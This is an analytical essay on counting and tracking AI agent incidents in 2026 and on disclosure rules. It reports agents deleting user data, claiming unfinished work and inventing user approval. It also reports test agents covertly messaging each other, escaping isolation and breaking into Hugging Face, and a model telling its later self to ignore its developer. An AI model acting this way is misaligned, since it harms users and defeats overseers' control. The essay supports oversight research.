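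The agents in these cases typically worked with code, files or online accounts. Some deleted data that their users wanted to keep or bypassed a block on their actions. Others gave themselves more access than they were allowed, or claimed to have finished work that they hadn't started. In a few cases, the agent invented a message from the user approving its actions.

The one incident that scored 8 is also among the best documented. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this.

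Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, though some people lost years of work or photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the worst cases are hard to attribute to scheming. An agent that erases a whole drive when asked to clear some temporary files may have misunderstood the request. Several cases also rely on the agent's confession after the user confronted it, which is weak evidence of a motive because language models often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true.

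The Observatory's reports that agents disobeyed or misled people are therefore more reliable than its suggestions about why they did so. The cause may not matter much to a user who has lost their files, but it matters to a developer, because a model that misunderstands instructions needs a different fix from one that hides what it is doing.

### Did misbehaviour rise fivefold?

The paper's main finding is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Chance is an implausible explanation for the increase in incidents, and a general rise in complaints about AI is unlikely to explain all of it. In the paper's statistical model, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the number of posts.

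However, the number of incidents that the Observatory finds depends on more than how AI systems behave:

incidents found = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share of cases that users post × share of those that the software catches

If the first three factors each rose 1.7-fold and the last stayed the same, the total would rise 4.9-fold (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7). The agents would be behaving 70% worse, rather than 390% worse. The total could also rise 4.9-fold with no change in behaviour per use.

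Greater use of agents probably explains much of the increase. OpenClaw, the free software behind both the deleted emails and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, came out only in November 2025, so it could have contributed little or nothing to the first month. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. An agent with access to a user's files can do things a chatbot can't, so a shift from chatbots to agents would produce more incidents even if the underlying models were no more deceptive.

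Attention is harder to assess. The number of screened posts is a crude measure of it, because those posts include jokes and vague worries. Programmers may have learned that a screenshot of a disobedient agent gets a big response, and started posting full transcripts where they once just complained. More posts would then have enough evidence to pass the threshold, even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

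Fakes seem less likely to explain the growth, because they would have had to increase far faster than general talk about AI misbehaviour. Screenshots are easy to doctor, though, and the paper doesn't report how many incidents came with a link to the original conversation, which is much harder to fake. A constant error rate in the scoring model wouldn't explain the rise either. If 0.1% of screened posts were false alarms throughout, removing them would leave about 34 incidents in the first month and 266 in the last, an even steeper increase.

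Newer models may really have been more inclined to misbehave. Several companies released more capable agents during these months, and an agent that works for longer has more chances to go wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as one of several explanations and say their method can't separate them.

The choice of threshold also makes the trend harder to interpret. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would leave 182 and a threshold of 7 would leave 30. The paper doesn't break down the monthly figures by score, so readers can't tell whether the stronger cases grew as fast as the weaker ones. According to the scoring model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should, in aggregate, be "a reliable indicator of trends", but 30 incidents in five months are too few for that. Publishing the monthly number of incidents that scored 6 or above would be an easy improvement.

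### The figures since March

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a summary of its August report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It recorded 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

Incidents almost doubled from June to July, but this was mostly a return to earlier levels, since June had only 5.3 a day, about half the March peak. July had 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the original study. The new record was about 8% above the old one.

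People almost certainly used agents more in July than in March. If the agents' behaviour and users' posting habits had stayed the same, July's count should have been well above March's. Perhaps agents misbehaved less often per task, or users stopped posting about familiar failures. The Observatory may also have changed its search terms or models since the prototype. The monthly totals don't show which of these happened, but they are a reason to doubt that misbehaviour per use rose steadily through 2026.

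News coverage may have contributed to the July increase. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* (2026) dates the first public news of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models to 16 July. Matias and Zhang point out that developers then quickly found similar, previously unnoticed incidents at other firms. Ordinary users may also have looked more closely at their own agents.

The published totals are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They imply that the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. Daily figures would show whether the increase came suddenly after 16 July, which would suggest that attention caused it, or had already begun.

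By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 "so far in 2026", but the total may include incidents from October 2025, when the data begins. IT之家 mentions 2026 in its headline but gives only an end date in the text. No later total seems to have appeared by early December.

### The missing denominator

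Even a perfect count of posts couldn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents perform or what share of failures users post. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that agents perform 10 million tasks in one day and the Observatory finds 10 incidents from that day. If users post one incident in 100, there were 1,000 incidents, or one for every 10,000 tasks. If they post one in 10,000, the same 10 incidents found would mean there were 100,000 in total, or one for every 100 tasks.

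Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their approach to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Officials can't confirm every report, but a cluster of them can justify an investigation. The comparison is fair but limited, because medicines regulators can also look up roughly how many people take a drug, and the Observatory has no equivalent figure for AI agents.

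*We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, proposed a way to fill this gap. Software would check records of real use for signs of scheming, and researchers would read the worst examples. They could divide the number of cases by the number of records to get a "scheming base rate". This would work far better than searching social media, but only those who hold the records could do it.

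The posts also come from an unrepresentative group. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so the Observatory probably collects many reports about coding agents and few about systems in schools or hospitals. Its published search terms are in English. Many professionals can't share transcripts from work, and users who don't notice that an agent has deceived them can't report it. The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher than the Observatory's count, as stated in the paper.

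### Tens of thousands of episodes at the companies

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes happened in the preceding months, in both internal tests and real use, and included attempts to avoid monitoring or to leave a closed test environment. Many of them were not yet public at the time.

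The Observatory's 1,664 incidents may have almost no overlap with a total of, say, 20,000, because the two figures count such different things. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that outsiders see about 8% of the problem.

| Source | What counts as one case | Where cases come from | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | A separate event outside experiments, with evidence scoring at least 5 | Users' posts on X | 306 in July 2026 |
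| AI Incident Database | An event in which AI caused harm or nearly did | Mostly news reports | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
| Companies' reviews, according to Mills | A problematic step by a model, including failed attempts | Internal tests and real use | Tens of thousands in "recent months" |

The OECD's monitor uses yet another unit. It recorded the news of the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents as a single incident, in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

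The companies' figure may also be less alarming than it sounds. Some of the tests resemble red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a closed environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it couldn't complete any other way. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 episodes. Unlike the Observatory's totals, the 1.5% figure is a rate, but it comes from a test designed to tempt the model and is weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use.

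The gap still suggests that outsiders miss a great deal, because some kinds of incident will never appear in a user's post. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by two frontier models during tests. Only the testers could have noticed them. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had seen. That attack also began in a test, so searching X would not have revealed it before somebody announced it.

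Other outside lists also depend on what companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Such a list can also make a company look more dangerous than others because it disclosed more incidents.

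*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The summer's discoveries support this, since companies with full access to their own records had overlooked incidents until the Hugging Face attack prompted them to search. The Observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That would help with cases that users can't see, but only if the companies look for them.

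Public posts will remain useful even if companies disclose more. A user may know that an agent broke an instruction even when the developer's software detects nothing unusual. People can also run freely available models on their own computers, where the developer receives no record. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a worm escaped, its victims would probably notice before any AI company did.

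## What a tracker of frontier deployments and incidents would need

A tracker that covered frontier models properly would combine an inventory of deployments with a database of incidents. A reader could look up a model, see who was running it and with what permissions, and find any incidents that followed. Parts of this exist already. The AI Agent Index describes agents on sale, the AI Incident Database records harm that reached the news, and developers publish safety reports. But these sources barely cover the models that developers use internally, and outsiders can't work out how often things go wrong.

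### What an entry should contain

Incident records based on news reports leave out much of what an engineer would need. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) names the model, describes the harm and explains why the monitor's software classed it as an incident. An engineer would also need to know which permissions the users had granted, which product was running the model and whether anyone had switched off a confirmation step. These details matter because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be destructive when it can write to a live database.

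Each deployment should have its own record, with incidents linked to it, because one deployment can lead to several incidents. The example entry below covers the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, using facts from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | "Internal Model 1", unreleased, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; exact version not public |
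| Developer and operator | OpenAI in both cases |
| Use | Internal test of the ability to attack software |
| Intended access | An isolated virtual computer and a service that supplies software packages |
| Access it obtained | The internet, Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI research cluster |
| Safeguards | Fewer than in OpenAI's products; no monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
| Dates | In training by June 2026; tests restarted by 8 July; OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July |
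| Current status | Quarantined, according to OpenAI's August account |
| Linked incident | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| Evidence | The developer's account, plus an investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research |
| Still unknown | Other internal uses of the model, and how many people could run it |

The simplest rule for a tracker is to include any use in which a model can act on real computers, whatever its purpose. That would cover tests like this one, which aren't quite deployments in the usual sense because nobody needs the answers. A tracker that left out tests would have had no record of this model before the break-in.

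Nobody outside OpenAI could have filled in this entry in June. Outsiders can fill it in now only because the model attacked another company and OpenAI then published a long account. For internal models that haven't caused a scandal, most rows would be blank, and a tracker should show those rows rather than omit them.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

OpenAI was testing several models on 898 security tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways to leave one another messages on the internal package service, and then to reach the internet through it. They looked for answers on other companies' systems.

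| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What an outside tracker could have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents on the package service | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 4–8 July | The service failed; OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests | OpenAI's security team, though the leaders of its response didn't know about the message board | Nothing |
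| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI; Hugging Face at some point before the 16th | Almost nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | The public | A breach, with no developer named |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | The public | The developer, and the fact that a test had gone wrong |
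| 26 August | OpenAI and the two nonprofits published their investigations | The public | The causes, the missing safeguards and the warning signs in May |

About seven weeks passed between someone at OpenAI noticing the first signs of the incident and the first public news of it. A tracker would have had no entry for it during that time, however many volunteers it had. The agents did copy some private test data to a public page on Hugging Face, but a stranger who found the page would have had no reason to connect it with OpenAI.

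OpenAI went public within about two days of understanding what had happened. The long delay came earlier, when one team had seen the warning signs but the people running the response had not. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The sources disagree about who found the link. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI says that its own alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face. Only eleven days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's version seems more likely, though the company has an interest in saying it found the problem itself. A tracker should record both versions and ask Hugging Face when the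 two companies first spoke.

### Sources outside the developer's control

Agents sometimes leave traces in public, and outsiders can find them without anyone's permission. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

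The discovery of OpenAI's wiki incident is probably the best example of what a civil society tracker can do alone. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records but exposed an incident that its leaders had reportedly known about for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* attributes the claim about the leaders' knowledge to Reuters. The method works only when agents write to a site that keeps its history, so a tracker would do well to archive suspicious pages as soon as it finds them.

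Outside testers are another source. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute had given the model internet access on purpose and had run it without the usual cyber safeguards. A tracker should record both facts, because ordinary customers would have used Mythos 5 with those safeguards in place.

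Users see failures that testers don't, but trackers such as the Loss of Control Observatory learn only about those that users post in public. OpenAI can search the conversations themselves, which outside trackers don't receive. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find failures from users' responses. A message such as "I told you not to touch that folder" can indicate a failure.

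Whistleblowers could have closed the gap in May and June. California's SB 53 protects employees who handle the most serious risks if they warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they go to a charity or a newspaper. A member of the team that noticed the agents' messages might also have reasonably doubted at the time that a few odd notes on an internal server were a catastrophic danger.

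### What developers disclose voluntarily

Safety reports can reveal things that outsiders would not have thought to ask about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called Model 2 as well as Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that also became public through a safety report. But these reports come out infrequently. Anthropic's describes its models as they stood on 15 July, so a tracker that relied on it would always be weeks or months behind.

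On 16 September, after the wiki episode, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a faster, standing process for disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in ways it didn't intend. These cases include models acting without authorisation, coordinating with each other or evading oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

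*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's process for disclosing incidents and the first six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer, and OpenAI may delay details for legal or security reasons. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

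OpenAI has published several incidents that probably would not have reached a newspaper otherwise. In one, a model wrote instructions into its own notes telling its later self to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. On two occasions, models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.

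OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed some cases long after they happened. A tracker should therefore record separately when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the public learned of it. Otherwise, a company that searches its old records thoroughly will seem to have had a sudden increase in failures.

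The scheme is an improvement, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But OpenAI still decides what counts as misalignment, which investigations are complex and when a legal reason justifies delay. It could also drop the scheme at any time. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that no industry-wide framework set "explicit disclosure standards" and that he hoped the company's reports would inform shared standards and regulation.

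### What the law requires them to report

Three sets of rules require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to a government.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
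| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a matter of routine |

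(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. California's rule on deception doesn't apply when a test was designed to provoke it. Developers that haven't signed the European code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself.)

These laws help governments much more than they help trackers. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, so the methods Public Law Project uses against British departments would fail there. An annual summary without names can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which model to avoid.

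The reporting triggers are also narrow. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so SB 53 would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both conditions. The European code fits better because it covers security breaches, but OpenAI announced its involvement before the code's five-day reporting deadline. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly under either security breaches or serious harm.

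Coverage of internal models is also weak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets these laws, applies its risk assessments to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but those summaries are also confidential.

None of the three would clearly have required a report in late May, when one could have done the most good. A better trigger would be a model gaining access that its operator hadn't granted. Engineers can usually establish this from logs without knowing why the model did it. OpenAI's agents met this condition when they first reached the internet. The problem is the number of reports this would require, since the leading companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes this autumn. Developers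 could file individual reports for cases in which a model reached somebody else's systems or got control of the developer's own, and send monthly totals for the rest.

### How much a public document can hide

Anthropic gave METR the internal version of its August report, which contains material missing from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

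An outsider who read only the public version could have followed every argument in it and still overestimated how well the monitoring works. Anthropic publicly admits that the monitoring misses some use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, but withholds the specifics, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is a good reason to withhold methods of evading the monitors, but a weaker one to withhold how often the monitors fail, since a tracker could publish failure rates without helping anyone evade them.

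For this review, METR's staff had access only to the internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes.

The terms improved later in the autumn. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it had no right to veto publication of their risk analysis. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered. A tracker should demand the same right to disclose redactions from any company that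 shows it secrets, so that readers can judge how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust.

The November review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that the difference between the public and private versions matters most. The public sentence was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

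Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors work under much stricter rules about personal relationships. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

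These are fair reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR published a harsh assessment of Anthropic's methods while Anthropic still had a veto, which suggests it can act as some check. The threat of withdrawal is the more serious problem, since only a law or a binding contract would remove it. Other evaluators with different friends and funders should see the same material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies, included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it is possible to get several developers to cooperate with at least one outsider.

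Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claims against a standard, as an accountant would. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't help develop that standard. A tracker should therefore publish as much of the evidence as it safely can, along with its verdict.

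### Grading the evidence

A tracker should grade each important claim separately, since an entry may have excellent evidence that something happened and poor evidence of the cause. Four grades would probably be enough.

| Grade | Evidence for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders have examined the original records and can publish what they found | An investigation with access to the logs |
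| B | The developer or an official body has published a detailed account | OpenAI's timeline of its response in July |
| C | Someone has supplied a checkable original, such as a link to a conversation or an archived page | The DSEwiki posts, before OpenAI confirmed them |
| D | One person's description or screenshot | Most posts about misbehaving agents |

An alert from a company's own monitoring software would not be enough for an A. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that a flag means only that somebody needs to review what the agent did. The software can flag legitimate work and miss real problems.

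Claims about causes need the most caution, including those companies make about themselves. In July Anthropic reported that its models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. According to a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it later told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A tracker that had recorded "misconfiguration" as the cause would have had to revise that part of its entry, but not its record that the models had entered the computers.

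An AI's review of a company's report is a poor substitute for an outside reader's. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and opened with a note that a Claude model was judging Anthropic's own assessment. The review may well have caught mistakes, and it costs little, but a tracker should not raise a claim's grade because of it.

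### Logs and rates

Anthropic's search of its own records shows that a search can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

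Outside access therefore helped before METR had read anything, because preparing the files led Anthropic to find its own mistake. The incident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the larger total includes many transcripts in which the model had no way to reach the outside world. Developers should divide by the number of runs in which the model could have misbehaved in this way, and publish that number for each type of access.

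An evaluator with access to logs could estimate a rate without reading everything. Suppose it draws n runs at random, finds no incidents and would catch a share s of any that were there. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then below roughly

3 ÷ (n × s)

If an evaluator checks 30,000 runs, finds no incidents, and would have caught any that occurred, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is one in 10,000. If it would have caught only half, the limit is one in 5,000. The evaluator can measure the share it catches by hiding known incidents in the sample. A company could allow this without making any conversations public, so privacy is not a good reason to refuse.

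A random sample would probably miss a very rare but disastrous event. At a rate of one incident per 120 million runs, an evaluator would need to read hundreds of millions of runs to have a good chance of seeing one. Random samples are useful for finding common failures, such as deleted files, but catching rare break-ins requires automated searches of every run and a duty to report what those searches find.

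### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then adds reports to a public database. The regulator will generally not penalize a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

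The key feature is that the people who collect reports can't punish anyone. McGregor credits aviation's blameless culture with making people willing to report, and wants the same for AI. Staff at AI companies could report near misses, such as the messages OpenAI's team saw in May, to a body separate from the regulator.

Copying the aviation reporting system exactly would not work for AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without names is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and colleagues would recognise almost any detailed account. Pilots also mainly fear the regulator, which can take their licence, whereas an AI researcher has more reason to fear an employer. The AI version would need strong protection against dismissal for people who report, and might have to hold back some reports until it could combine them with similar ones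 from other companies.

The Observatory's makers compare their work to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug was responsible. Drug companies must normally report serious cases within 15 days. The regulator publishes summaries for each medicine and asks for extra vigilance about new ones, which carry a black triangle on their leaflets.

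A tracker could borrow the black triangle by asking users to report even minor oddities during a model's first few months. It could also copy the scheme's combination of voluntary reports from the public and compulsory ones from companies, since each group sees things the other misses. Even after six decades, the regulator estimates that it hears about only one in ten serious reactions, so an AI tracker shouldn't expect to do better at first. Each entry would also need the exact model version because, while a medicine stays the same from one packet to the next, developers can change a model overnight under the same name.

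### Money, corrections and delays

The tracker should not accept money, free computing, or early access to products from the companies it covers. Foundations could pay for the first few years. But many people who fund work on AI safety also have friends at AI companies or investments in them, so the tracker should disclose its donors and their interests. A compulsory fee on large developers would be a steadier source of money, and would be acceptable if a public body collected it and the companies had no say in how the tracker spent it.

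A tracker that accuses rich companies of misconduct will also need a lawyer and insurance against defamation claims. It should give companies a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to comment on a draft entry, but should not let them veto it. It should publish their reply beside the entry, keep old versions of the entry visible, and send corrections to anyone who republishes its data.

A tracker should publish security details later than other facts about an incident. When OpenAI learned that its agents had exploited a flaw in the package service, it told the service's maker. Security researchers commonly give a supplier about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A tracker could immediately announce that an incident had happened, who was involved and how serious it was, but withhold how the flaw was exploited until the fix was ready or the deadline had passed. It should state in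 the public entry which details are missing and when it will publish them.

### What developers object to

Developers argue that incident reports could teach attackers and future models how to escape. This concern is serious for descriptions of methods but weak for most other details in a report. Nobody could use the date of an incident, the model's name or the list of disabled safeguards to break into anything. OpenAI published a detailed timeline of the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after announcing its involvement, which suggests that a company can disclose a lot fairly soon.

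Their second objection is that companies get punished in public and in court for being honest. OpenAI's recent experience will not reassure them, since California sued it over the break-in less than three months after it published its account. McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might make the company's own products safer, but competitors and the public would learn nothing.

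A reporting duty that applies to every large developer would solve part of this problem, because a company would no longer look worse merely for reporting more than its rivals. Lawmakers could also copy the aviation rule and bar regulators from basing a fine on a prompt, honest report. They shouldn't also protect the company from lawsuits by its victims. Hugging Face, for example, should still be able to sue using evidence from its own servers, even if OpenAI's report couldn't be used as evidence.

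Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for most training and testing of its strongest models. Filling in a common form would add little expense by comparison. It could be a burden for a start-up or a university laboratory, so the duty should depend on a developer's size and on what its models can do.

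### What charities can do, and what needs a law

Civil society groups could build much of this now. They could agree on a common record, link their existing databases to it, grade the evidence and list the questions each developer has refused to answer. They could archive public traces, as the researchers did with DSEwiki. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to accept incident reports from the public, so a tracker could file its findings there.

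A well-documented email from a charity to a developer could start a legal deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI lists outside users and the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, and says it will then assess whether the law requires a report. Such an email would also make it difficult for the company to claim later that it hadn't known.

Embedding evaluators at a developer and obtaining samples of its logs both require the developer's consent. Groups can ask for this access and publish the names of developers that refuse. A company that has already given METR access will find it awkward to explain why it refused a second evaluator.

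Only a law can make an unwilling company hand over logs and usage figures, report near misses, or let its staff talk to an outside tracker without losing their jobs. A law is also needed to make the reports public. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have working systems and face less political opposition, and broaden the scheme later. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. Starting with security makes sense if the definition of an incident includes models that exceed their permissions. A narrower definition would leave out cases where models invent data or hide their mistakes, which made up several of OpenAI's first six reports.

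The state laws may not last in their present form. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubts that it would clearly be better than passing nothing. If Congress passed something similar, the incident reports that now go to California might go to the federal government or stop altogether. The outcome would depend on a few lines of the bill, and trackers should already be lobbying over them.
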